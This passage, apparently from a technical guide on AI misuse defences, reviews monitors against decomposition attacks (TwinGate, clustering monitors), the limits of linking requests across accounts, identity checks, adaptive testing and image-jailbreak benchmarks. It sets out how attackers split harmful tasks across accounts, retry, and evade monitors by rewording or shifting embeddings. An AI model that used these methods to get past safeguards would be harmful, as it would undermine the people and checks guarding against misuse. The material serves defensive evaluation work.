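$$\mathcal{L}_i = \log \sum_{j \neq i} e^{s_{ij}} \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{p \in P(i)} s_{ip}$$

Here *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity of requests *i* and *j*, the dot product of their vectors divided by a constant that controls how sensitive the loss is to differences. *P(i)* is the set of other requests in the batch with the same harmful aim, and *j* runs over every request in the batch except *i*. The loss falls when requests with the same harmful aim move closer together and all others move away. Harmless requests appear only in the first term, so training pushes them away from the attacks without pulling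 them towards each other. A version that also pulled related harmless requests together performed far worse. The training data also include each harmful request in its undivided form, which gives the vectors of its pieces a common point to move towards.

When a new request arrives, TwinGate takes these steps:

1. Each encoder turns the request into a vector.
2. If the frozen encoder's vector nearly matches that of an earlier request, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision.
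3. If not, TwinGate compares the trained encoder's vector with those of all earlier requests. It blocks the new request if the closest one is more similar than a set threshold.
4. TwinGate allows everything else, and stores both vectors and the decision.

Step 2 prevents many false alarms. Thousands of people may ask the same harmless question, and without this step the trained encoder would match later requests to earlier ones and block them.

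TwinGate blocks a request after a single close match. Requiring two matches lowered the share of attacks caught from 77% to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%. Requiring more matches also gave the attacker more answers before the first block, which came on average at request 2.65 with one match and at request 4.11 with three. The first piece of an attack normally gets through however many matches are required, because TwinGate has no earlier piece to match it with.

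Sun and colleagues tested TwinGate on harmful aims that were not in its training data. It caught more than 76% of them at a false positive rate (FPR) below 0.2%. They counted an attack as caught if TwinGate blocked at least one of its pieces, so the figure doesn't show whether the attacker could have got that piece by asking again. TwinGate's FPR is much lower than the rate of above 10% for a monitor that reread a window of recent requests, but it is still up to twice the 0.1% that a large service might accept.

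TwinGate adds little delay. Its encoders have about 400 million parameters each and can run while the protected model is still processing the prompt. On a server with four graphics processors, it handled over 1,700 requests a second, 99% of them in less than 0.3 seconds.

Memory is a tighter limit. One processor with 40 gigabytes of memory could hold about 6 million requests, which a service with 10 million requests a day would fill in about 14 hours. An attacker could wait between steps until the earlier ones were no longer in memory. To make this harder, TwinGate merges similar old entries when its memory is full. Detection still worked well when the memory had room for only a quarter of the traffic, but became noticeably worse at 15%. More memory would help against patient attackers, but the service would keep data about everyone's requests for longer, which Sun and colleagues recognise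 as a privacy problem.

TwinGate also did well against attackers who adapted. An automated attacker that devised its own subquestions had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99% with no defence and 9% with TwinGate. Having another model reword every piece raised this to 16%. The ASR reached 18% when the attacker had full access to the trained encoder and could add text that moved each request's vector away from those already blocked. Extra attempts barely increased the ASR further. TwinGate stored the failed attempts, which made later pieces of the same attack easier to match.

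The rule in step 3 doesn't check whether the earlier request was harmful or came from the same person, so two strangers who each want an innocent piece of the same harmful task could trigger a block. These tests barely cover that weakness, because their harmless requests came from general collections of instructions, and the researchers did not deliberately include any that ask for the same thing as a piece of an attack.

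### Clustering weak signals from many transcripts

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) had already proposed monitoring a stream of requests for hidden misuse. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, developed a version for agents in May 2026. It looks for groups of related transcripts that are each slightly suspicious:

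1. An ordinary monitor, which is a small language model, gives each request and its conversation a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An encoder turns the conversation into a vector. Software assigns it to the clusters with the most similar centres, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious transcripts and discards duplicates.
4. A language model reviews the request if its own score is high, or if the top scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold. It reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious transcripts, then allows or refuses it.

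Suppose the ordinary monitor refuses requests that score above 0.9, and a cluster goes to review when its five highest scores total more than 2 (both thresholds are invented). Five accounts that each score 0.45 would pass the ordinary monitor. If they are in the same cluster, their scores total 2.25, so the next request goes to review.

Clusters also keep the search fast, since the software compares a new conversation with the cluster centres rather than every stored transcript. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor alone, because few reached step 4. A service without a monitor would also need extra computation for step 1, which runs on every request.

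For the test, Brown and colleagues built an attack in which a weak model divided difficult cybersecurity exercises among stronger agents that didn't know the goal. The weak model solved none of the exercises alone, but it solved 37% by giving the agents subtasks disguised as ordinary engineering work. At modest false positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks split within one conversation, but only about 20% of these distributed attacks.

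The researchers then mixed the attacks with harmless agent conversations and tuned both monitors. The table shows the share of attacks in which each monitor refused at least one harmful request, and the share of harmless conversations in which it refused something.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
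| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The clustering monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. On a measure that reflects the slowest detections, the attacker completed 25.4 harmful steps before a refusal, compared with 37.2 under the ordinary monitor. The clustering monitor achieved this at a more sensitive setting that affected 4.3% of harmless conversations.

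Brown and colleagues report that the lead over the ordinary monitor narrows as the amount of harmless traffic becomes very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the false positive rates differ between the two levels of traffic. Even a hundred harmless conversations for each attacking one is an unusually high concentration of attacks, since the service in the earlier base-rate example had 100,000 requests for each attack.

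Six people with full access to the monitor then spent two months attacking it. They found that renaming files or changing the vocabulary could spread an attack over neighbouring clusters and delay the review. The researchers responded by assigning each request to several related clusters instead of one. Unexpectedly, the exercise also showed that the monitor could group ordinary jailbreak attempts, because people tended to reuse variants of the same prompt when they changed accounts. Attackers who vary their requests more carefully leave fewer similar prompts to group, and Brown and colleagues say that their monitor doesn't solve the problem.

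### Who combines the answers

Both defences have to infer from the traffic which requests belong together. In August 2026, Bowen Sun, who had led the work on TwinGate, and four colleagues examined the limits of this inference in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. The paper distinguishes two ways of grouping requests. A *linkable group* contains the requests that the service can connect, for example because they come from the same account. An *access coalition* contains all the requests whose answers reach the same party. If one attacker uses ten unconnected accounts, the requests form ten linkable groups but only one access coalition. The service can't observe the coalition, because the attacker combines the answers elsewhere.

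Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of a harmful program, and each piece also has ordinary uses. The accounts might belong to three unrelated programmers or to one attacker. If the requests, account details and timing are the same in both cases, a defence that relies only on them cannot distinguish the two. Allowing all three requests would let an attacker succeed, but blocking any of them could refuse an innocent programmer.

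This is called a non-identification argument because the available data fit both explanations and can't be used to determine which is true. A more capable detector doesn't help, because anything it computes from the traffic, such as a risk score, a summary or a draft of the model's reply, would be the same in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the service needs evidence from another source.

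The argument covers only cases where the traffic is the same. The study allows the defender to use any clue that links the accounts, such as one card used to pay for all three, so its results apply only to attackers who leave no such clues.

### What it costs to stop a single attempt

Even without knowing who combines the answers, a defence can stop attacks by blocking some of the necessary pieces for everyone. The cost depends on how many harmless people want those pieces. A *matched request* is a harmless user's request for the same functionality as one step of an attack. If the attacker tries each step only once, and nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from the matched ones, the lowest possible ASR is

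$$ASR = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

*B* is the average number of matched requests that the defence blocks. *D* is the number of matched requests for the step with the fewest in each harmful task, added up over all tasks. The ASR here is the rate for the task that the defence protects least well.

The formula follows from the least disruptive way to stop a task, which is to block only the step that the fewest harmless users need. The defence can't tell which request for that step is the attacker's, so it has to block the matched harmless requests just as often. The best policy makes one random choice for the whole period. With probability *B/D*, it blocks every request for the chosen step of each task, and otherwise it blocks nothing.

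Suppose one task has two steps with 3 and 5 matched requests, and another has two steps with 2 and 4. Then *D* is 3 + 2 = 5. A defence that blocks one matched request on average can lower the ASR only to 80%. To reach zero, it has to block 5 of the 14 matched requests.

The study's example has 91 tasks with 365 steps in total, about four per task, and one matched request for each step. The defence has to block one step in each task. *D* is 91, so an ASR of zero means blocking 91 of the 365 matched requests, or 24.93%. With the 11,393 matched requests the researchers collected for their main experiment, *D* is 1,998 and an ASR of zero means blocking 17.54% of them. If the defence may block only 1% of those requests, the formula gives a minimum ASR of about 94%.

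Account history can greatly improve the trade-off. If harmless users request a particular function from established accounts while the attacker always uses new ones, the defence can block requests for that function from new accounts only. In the study's most favourable arrangement, this reduced the ASR to zero while blocking about 0.8% of matched requests. If harmless users also use new accounts, the share blocked goes back up to 17.54%.

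### What changes when the attacker can retry

A blocked attacker can reword the request, open another account and ask again. Let *r<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that the service allows one attempt at step *i*, and let *R* be the number of attempts at each step. If the attempts are independent, the chance of completing the whole attack is

$$V_R = \prod_i \left[1 - (1 - r_i)^R\right]$$

The term (1 − *r<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*R*</sup> is the chance that every attempt at a step fails, and the product gives the chance that all the steps succeed. With four steps and *r* = 0.5, an attacker with one attempt per step succeeds 0.5<sup>4</sup> = 6% of the time. Two attempts per step raise this to 32%, and five raise it to 88%. Harmless users would not tolerate a service that blocked half of all such requests. If the service blocked only a tenth of them, the attack would succeed 66% of the time with one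 attempt per step and 96% with two.

Retries also remove most of the advantage of account history. In the favourable arrangement, when no more than 1% of matched requests could be blocked, the attack success rate was 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen.

An attacker can also learn which kinds of wording and account get through. The researchers simulated this with Thompson sampling, a standard method that tries several options and increasingly chooses those that have worked. The method's only feedback was whether the service allowed or blocked each request. The median attack success rate (ASR) was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who always used the same approach. The defender learns much less from the same decisions, because a block doesn't reveal whether the person was an attacker.

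The formula assumes that failed attempts don't make later ones harder. In TwinGate's tests they did, because TwinGate stored them and so had more to match later attempts against. A defence can also make retries useless by always refusing one necessary step, which makes *r* zero for that step, but then harmless users can't get help with that step either.

Harmless users can also try again after a wrongful block. If a service measures harm by the number of users who never get an answer, rather than the number of blocked requests, the study's formula for the best trade-off no longer depends on the number of retries. The limit would still be severe, but retries would not make it worse.

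### Ten policies on 91 tasks

To test defences, the researchers wrote programming tasks with unauthorised aims and ran them only in a sandbox. For a task to qualify, two commercial screening models had to refuse it. A local model without safeguards also had to fail the task alone but complete it when it could send the service a separate, harmless-looking request for each step. The main dataset has 91 such tasks. Each of the 11,393 matched requests produced code that passed the same tests as the code for the corresponding attack step.

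For each step, the researchers then rotated which request counted as the attacker's, so that a defence could not succeed just by recognising the original wording. A policy could block at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ordinary requests. The table gives results, in percent, for one attempt per step. "Familiar" tasks resemble those used to develop the defences, and "new" tasks come from families the defences had not encountered.

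| Policy | ASR, familiar | Matched blocked, familiar | ASR, new | Matched blocked, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Word patterns in the request | 94.6 | 1.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian, a guard model | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Clustering, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Running summary of requests | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
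| Language model with a list of known tasks | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
| Neutral notes on each request, judged together | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Matching to known attack steps | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Exact record of all steps released to anyone | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

Each of the ten policies, including "no defence", either failed to stop most attacks or blocked more matched requests than the cap allowed. Under the policies that stayed within both caps, at least 97.6% of attacks succeeded. The running summary, based on *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, seems to work on new tasks only because it blocked almost two-thirds of the matched requests.

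The researchers gave the last policy exact information about which step each request would provide, which no real service has. The policy stopped every attack by withholding the final missing piece of each task, whichever account requested it. When the researchers tracked the steps just as exactly but separately for each account, an attacker who used a new account for every request always succeeded.

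In an easier test, the word-pattern and step-matching policies kept the average attack success rate below 9% for a single attempt. One retry raised it to almost 99% for both.

The results for the policies that use language models need some caution because the judging model had only 2 billion parameters and read at most the first 400 characters of a request. Nearly all the matched requests began with a long background passage, so the text the model read usually didn't include the request itself. A better implementation might score differently. The result for the exact record is stronger evidence, because it involved no reading errors and the record still had to block more than a fifth of the matched requests.

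### Why TwinGate caught nothing the second time

TwinGate blocked no attacks in this experiment, although it had caught more than 76% in its own experiment. This was partly because it read only the first 64 tokens of each request, while typical requests in the new dataset had well over 1,000. For matched requests, more than half of those 64 tokens were standard introductory wording.

The researchers fixed this by removing the shared wording and letting the encoder read up to 512 tokens. TwinGate could then partly distinguish requests for attack steps from unrelated traffic (AUROC 0.78), but it did about as well as guessing at distinguishing the original attack requests from matched ones (AUROC 0.496). It still blocked nothing at a setting that met both caps. Almost every request of either kind closely resembled some earlier one, so no threshold could separate them.

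The most important difference is in the harmless traffic. In the April tests, few harmless users are likely to have wanted the same things as the attackers, so TwinGate could do well by recognising the type of request attacks contain. In the August experiment, many harmless users wanted exactly the same code as the attackers and differed only in what they would do with it, so recognising the type of request was no longer enough.

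The August test used the published version of TwinGate without retraining it on long programming requests, so the result isn't a fair measure of the best TwinGate could do. Retraining might help it recognise attack steps, but wouldn't help it tell an attacker from a harmless user who asks for the same step. The 18% ASR from the April study is therefore most relevant to subjects where harmless users rarely need those steps.

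### How common matched requests are

No public data show how often harmless users ask for the same pieces as attackers, or how often attackers combine answers from several accounts. The August study constructed its matched requests, so it measures the trade-off but not how often a real service would face it.

In one of the study's simulated traffic mixes, matched requests made up 0.061% of harmless traffic. Blocking a quarter of them would affect only about 0.016% of all harmless requests, well below the 0.1% that a large service might accept. The researchers reject this percentage as the main measure because adding unrelated traffic lowers it without reducing the number of people refused.

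Both figures are useful to a builder. A service might accept the low overall rate, but the refusals would fall repeatedly on the same groups, such as security engineers who need a blocked function for their work. Biologists had a similar experience with Claude Fable 5. The service would also need to have a complete list of harmful tasks and recognise their steps almost perfectly. In the experiment, only the exact record met both conditions.

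### Verified identity

Evidence from outside the requests can change these limits. If it let a service reliably connect all of one person's accounts, the service could keep a single record for that person and use a method like Magnet.

AI companies have begun to check identities, though mainly for reasons other than detecting these attacks. According to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, OpenAI has required identity documents since April 2025 from organisations that want to use its advanced models through its API. It accepts only physical documents, and each can verify only one organisation every 90 days. An attacker who wants ten verified organisations at once therefore needs ten people's documents.

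Anthropic's checks are more selective. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the policy applies to a small subset of users whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also mentions checks for access to certain capabilities. Users asked to verify need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The company does not accept scans, digital licences or temporary paper documents.

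Checking only some users gives limited protection against decomposition attacks. If every request looks harmless and comes from a new account, the service may have no reason to flag any of them. Checking everyone who asks for a sensitive type of help would cover more attackers, but it would also affect every harmless user who asks for it.

Identity verification raises considerable privacy concerns. A verification company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies for Anthropic, and SC Media reports that the process can include a template of the user's facial geometry. Anthropic says it does not train models on the data but can view the records when necessary, for example to review an appeal. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about a wider problem, the concentration of identity data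 on very large numbers of people in a few companies. Linking a person's identity to their chatbot questions makes the record even more sensitive, since people ask about their health, work and relationships.

Some people would lose access altogether, perhaps because they have no accepted document or only a digital one. Others may find the process hard to complete. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) studies the barriers blind and low-vision people face when verifying their identity for government services. A check that requires a clear photograph of a document and a live selfie could create similar barriers.

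Identity checks also can't show who works with whom. Two verified people can combine their answers as easily as one person with two accounts. Conversely, if a company's employees share an account, the service may combine their unrelated requests into something that looks like an attack. Resellers make this worse, because one account can carry requests from many customers.

### Costlier accounts and limits on outputs

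A service can also charge for new accounts or make them slower to open. A fee alone would have to be high to deter attackers. In the August study's tests on new task families, an attack needed an average of between 3.5 and 5.4 requests, depending on the defence, even when the attacker could make up to five attempts at each step. If each request came from a new account and each account had a hypothetical fee of $10, the average attack would cost at most about $54. A fee large enough to deter a determined attacker would first exclude many students and people in poorer countries.

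Waiting periods may be more effective, because account history helped so much in the study's favourable arrangement. A service could let new accounts ask ordinary questions immediately but hold back sensitive functions until they had a record of normal use. This needs less personal data than an identity check, but it would inconvenience honest newcomers, and attackers could prepare accounts in advance or buy old ones. Limiting retries would have a similar effect on attackers, but only if they couldn't avoid the limit by switching accounts.

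Another option is to control what users can do with the outputs. For example, an agent could test software inside the provider's sandbox and return a report instead of the code. A provider could also let customers use powerful tools only on systems they have shown they own. These measures make it harder to combine pieces from different accounts, but they would frustrate developers who need the code, and the provider would have to observe more of its customers' work. They also offer little protection when the dangerous piece is information, because anyone who can read an answer can copy it.

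*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* lists verified identity, payment, rate limits and restricted tools as possible ways around its limits, but tests none of them. Even a provider that adopted them all would have no record of steps the attacker sent to another company. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of the distillation campaigns with other AI laboratories and cloud providers. Sharing evidence of decomposition attacks would intrude more on privacy, because that evidence would consist largely of harmless-looking requests, most of them from people who had done nothing wrong.

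## Testing a defence against attackers who adapt

TwinGate did well in its developers' own test but blocked no attacks in a later one. Most other defences have been tested against only one or two sets of attacks, often chosen by the defence's developers. Real attackers can try something else when an attack fails, so a useful test has to let its attackers do the same.

### A test procedure

A builder can test a defence in six steps:

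1. State what the attacker knows, what the attacker sees after each attempt, and how many attempts the attacker gets.
2. Choose thresholds on separate data, and leave them alone during the test.
3. Attack the complete service, then repeat the attacks with the defence switched off.
4. Send harmless requests that resemble the attacks.
5. Have people check a sample of the automated judge's verdicts.
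6. Report each rate with its uncertainty.

For step 1, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate how any change to the input would affect the output. An attacker with black-box access and scores can only send inputs, but gets back numbers such as a detector's confidence. At the lowest level, which customers of a commercial service usually have, the attacker sees only the final reply. But if the service uses a public guard such as Llama Guard 4, customers can download it and practise on their own copy, which gives them white-box access to that part of the system.

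Attackers also do better when they know how a defence works. An automated attacker succeeded against MELON, a detector of injected instructions, in 76% of cases without knowing how the defence worked, and in 95% with full knowledge of the paper and the code. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system, in line with the usual assumption in computer security that attackers know how a system works.

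The number of attempts can matter just as much. In the August study of unlinkable accounts, a single retry defeated two of the policies.

Step 2 stops testers from choosing a threshold that makes the defence look better than it is. Such a choice made one of the conversation monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested look about four times as good at flagging attacks in time. If testers change the threshold after seeing which attacks got through, they need new attacks for the next round, because they have fitted the defence to the old ones.

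### Separating the guard's refusals from the model's

A protected service can refuse a request because the guard blocked it or because the model declined to answer. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds of refusal separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. This takes no extra data, because the guard returns a fixed message when it blocks a request and the model never receives it. They put WildGuard, a text-only guard, in front of two open VLMs and sent 100 harmful requests in each test.

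When the requests were typed in a disguised form, the guard blocked 28–30 of them and the models refused another 34–44, so fewer than half of the refusals came from the guard. When the requests were in images, the guard blocked none, and every refusal came from the model. When the researchers gave the guard the undisguised requests, it blocked 98. A results table could describe all three tests in the same words. A guard in real use would not receive the undisguised requests, but testers can supply them by accident because some test software stores both versions side by side.

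A defence can look much more effective when it is tested with the original requests instead of what an attacker would send. ECSO, which has the VLM answer again from a description of the image, lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 8 to 38 percentage points when it received the original requests. When it received only what an attacker would send, the changes ranged from a 7-point fall to a 4-point rise, and none was statistically significant. These attacks paired disguised text with an irrelevant picture, so the result doesn't show how well ECSO handles harmful pictures.

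Testers also need to measure how often harmful requests succeed without the defence. With Qwen3-VL-8B alone, only 3% of plain harmful requests succeeded as text and 6% as images, which left little for a guard to improve. With Pixtral 12B, 60% of the image requests succeeded with no guard, and 59% and 61% succeeded with two text-only guards. GuardReasoner-VL, which reads images, reduced the success rate to 2%.

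### Harmless requests that look like attacks

A guard can reach an attack success rate (ASR) of zero by blocking every request. Zhang, Guan and colleagues found a case close to this with Google's Gemini models, where the set-up with the lowest ASR also refused 74–100% of comparable harmless requests.

The false positive rate (FPR) depends heavily on which harmless requests the testers choose. In one test with 100 harmful typed requests, WildGuard blocked all of them and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. The published differences between harmful and harmless block rates imply that WildGuard also blocked 13% of ordinary harmless requests and 78% of harmless requests that sound alarming, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 1% and 10%. Testing only on ordinary requests would hide most of the difference in FPR between the two guards.

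For image attacks, the harmless requests should also copy the attack's format, as SelfGuard's developers did when they rendered harmless questions as pictures. *Omni-UBench* (2026) pairs harmless pictures with text patterns extracted for this purpose, so that the whole query is harmless. False-positive rates measured on typed prompts are a poor substitute. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool, all measured on harmless text prompts.

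Some attackers may try to cause false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies attacks that make multimodal guards label safe inputs as unsafe. Someone could use such an attack to stop a service from handling other people's documents, so testers should try it on any guard that screens material from strangers.

### Disagreements between judges

Most studies use another model to decide whether an attack succeeded, and the choice of judge can change the result. *MMJ-Bench* used two judges on attacks that put the harmful request in an image. On LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4 counted 84% of the *FigStep* attacks as successful, while a classifier from the benchmark HarmBench counted 50.5%. The researchers suspect that the VLM often described the harmful content without carrying out the request, and that only GPT-4 counted these descriptions as harmful.

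An automated attacker can also learn to fool the judge. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker earned high scores by repeating a string many times, which made the model more likely to echo it, so the scores didn't reflect the strength of the defence. The researchers manually checked every attack they reported.

### What zero successes can prove

Suppose that each attack attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is

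$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attacks all fail falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after a test with no successes, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A defence that stops all 300 attacks in a test may therefore have a success rate of 1%, which would mean about one success a day at a service that receives 100 attacks a day.

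The same rule applies to false alarms. To show that an FPR is below 0.1%, a builder needs about 3,000 harmless requests without a single alarm. Even a guard with a true FPR of 0.05% would fail that test 78% of the time, so in practice the builder needs a larger test that allows a few alarms.

Independent tests are difficult to arrange. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests are closer to ten tests than to 300, because a guard that detects one wording will probably detect many of the others. The limit of 3/*n* also applies only to attacks like those in the sample. If a defence stops 300 attacks that use one method, that is almost no evidence that it will stop the next method an attacker might try.

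### OmniSafeBench-MM

The main comparison of image defences, *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia and colleagues, December 2025), uses attacks that the testers prepare in advance and do not adapt to each defence. It includes 13 attacks, 15 defences and, by its own count, 18 models, although its appendix lists 16. *MMJ-Bench*, an earlier comparison, had six attacks, four defences and six models.

Jia and colleagues score each reply from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and from 1 to 5 for how well it fits the request and for how much detail it gives. They count an attack as successful only if all three scores are at least 3. A harmful but vague reply therefore counts as a failed attack, which lowers the attack success rate compared with studies that count any harmful reply.

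The researchers tested only some combinations. For the main comparison of defences, they ran four attacks against GPT-4o with 13 defences that work outside the model. FigStep shows the request as text in an image, CS-DJ distracts the model with a complex picture, HIMRD splits the request between image and text, and MML encodes the request. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent. The last three defences check the reply, and the others act on the input.

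| Defence on GPT-4o | FigStep | CS-DJ | HIMRD | MML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.67 | 23.00 | 12.87 | 56.60 |
| AdaShield-S | 1.27 | 9.07 | 1.40 | 37.93 |
| UniGuard | 6.33 | 3.53 | 3.87 | 49.53 |
| DPS | 3.13 | 10.47 | 5.00 | 42.13 |
| JailGuard | 9.13 | 3.13 | 10.07 | 56.13 |
| ECSO | 8.27 | 13.20 | 5.67 | 27.47 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 8.47 | 19.07 | 3.00 | 55.60 |
| LlavaGuard | 9.20 | 21.40 | 12.13 | 56.27 |
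| QGuard | 2.60 | 18.67 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 9.40 | 21.60 | 1.27 | 55.67 |
| CIDER | 9.20 | 3.20 | 10.13 | 55.47 |
| MLLM-Protector | 4.60 | 14.87 | 3.73 | 0.27 |
| ShieldLM | 9.07 | 21.07 | 7.20 | 56.27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.53 | 18.40 | 7.60 | 19.93 |

No defence did best against all four attacks. Llama Guard 4 cut HIMRD's success rate from 12.87% to 1.27% but barely changed MML's, which went from 56.60% to 55.67%. Presumably it could detect HIMRD's split requests when given both halves together, but couldn't decode MML's encoded ones.

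MLLM-Protector cut MML's success rate to 0.27%. It checks each reply for harm and has a second model rewrite harmful ones, so it doesn't need to decode the request. Checking replies doesn't guarantee protection, however, since ShieldLM also does this and MML still succeeded 56.27% of the time.

JailGuard, which looks for answers that change when the picture changes slightly, cut CS-DJ's success rate from 23.00% to 3.13% but had almost no effect on *FigStep* or MML. ECSO roughly halved the success rates of HIMRD and MML. Given what Zhang, Guan and colleagues found, a builder should check which version of the request ECSO received in the test before relying on its result.

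Jia and colleagues tested safety fine-tuning separately, on LLaVA-1.5. The table below uses the figures from their results table, which differ slightly from those in the study's text.

| LLaVA-1.5 | FigStep | CS-DJ | HIMRD | MML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 15.47 | 0.00 | 20.20 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned on VLGuard | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 1.13 |

VLGuard worked well against the two attacks that had succeeded on the original model. The other two columns show little about VLGuard, because those attacks almost never worked on the original model either. LLaVA-1.5 is an old, small model that probably couldn't follow them. *MMJ-Bench* describes a similar case, in which InstructBLIP seemed to resist *FigStep* but was only repeating the text in the image. A weak model's low ASR can rise when its developer makes it more capable.

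### What the benchmark leaves out

*OmniSafeBench-MM* doesn't test defences on harmless requests, although Jia and colleagues write that some defences make models less helpful. This makes the best results in the table hard to interpret. QGuard and MLLM-Protector may have detected the harm in MML attacks, or they may have reacted to the unusual format, in which case they would also block harmless requests written the same way.

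*MMJ-Bench* did measure performance on ordinary picture questions, using older models. The table gives scores on MM-Vet, where 1 is the maximum.

| Model | No defence | JailGuard | CIDER | VLGuard | AdaShield-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

JailGuard and CIDER were the two best defences against CS-DJ in the newer benchmark, but here they often made the model much less useful. JailGuard halved Qwen-VL's score. VLGuard had little effect on any of the three models' scores, but it protected Qwen-VL poorly, only reducing the success rate of *FigStep* attacks from 42% to a third. AdaShield-A did no harm to Qwen-VL's score but halved LLaVA-1.5's, so a builder can't assume that a defence will reduce a different model's usefulness by the same amount.

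The benchmark is also a year old, and the commercial models in it have successors. Its results show that a change of model can matter a lot. MML succeeded on 15.27% of requests to GPT-5 with no added defence, while 11 of the 13 defences left GPT-4o with a higher success rate for the attack. None of the benchmark's attacks combines answers from separate requests, so it doesn't test monitors that follow a conversation or an account.

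In August 2026, Cui, Pang and colleagues reported results on later models in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*. Their attacker, which learns from its failures, reached an ASR of 79% on Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 83% on ByteDance's Seed 2.0, both without added defences. They tested defences only on GPT-4o, so even their results don't show how well a guard protects the newest models.

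### Why fixed attacks overstate security

A defence trained or adjusted on public attacks may recognise the style of those attacks without recognising harm in general. *SingGuard* reports that guards trained on jailbreak templates get nearly maximal scores on some jailbreak benchmarks. In its comparison, the guard SafeGuard-VL had an F1 of 93.2 on JailBreakV but only 52.2 on VLGuard and 61.9 on SPA-VL. An average over many old attacks would hide such gaps.

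Testing against fixed attacks gives a developer an advantage that disappears in deployment, where attackers can change their approach after being blocked. This is true even if the developer never trains on the test attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested how much this matters for text models by attacking 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Their automated attackers proposed inputs, scored the results and used the most promising ones to write the next batch. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences. In the original evaluations, most of the 12 had rates near zero.

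| Defence | How it works | ASR in adaptive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful replies | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
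| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen for attacks with a detector | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens for attacks with a detector | 71% |

On the fixed attacks in the same benchmark, attack success rates were as low as 1% against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%. Anyone relying on those figures would have thought the defences had almost solved the problem.

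Human attackers did even better than automated ones. More than 500 people entered a public competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a selected set of cases that both groups attempted, automated search succeeded in 69% and the people collectively in 100%. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to try to break their own defence by hand, since developers are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

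These results should be applied to image jailbreaks with care, because none of the tests used images. Ten of the 12 defences were tested against injected instructions or similar changes of task, and only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against users who ask for harmful help. The attackers also had generous resources, and those facing the detectors received the detectors' confidence scores, which a commercial service would normally keep secret. The researchers wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. Effort also matters to a builder, because a defence that takes weeks to beat will deter some people. Anthropic's bounty programmes give more evidence about effort, because they recorded the hours that participants spent.

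Cui and colleagues directly compared fixed and learning attackers on VLMs. On the same 1,680 harmful requests to GPT-4o, the standard fixed attack from MM-SafetyBench succeeded 10% of the time and the learning attacker 82%. A builder who tested with only the standard attack would have underestimated the risk eightfold.

### Attacks on VLMs that have several filters

In *Multi-Faceted Attack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 VLMs, including commercial ones that filter their input and output. They reported that attacks succeeded 58.5% of the time overall and 52.8% on commercial models. A single picture prepared with one open model also succeeded 44.3% of the time on nine models it had not been designed for.

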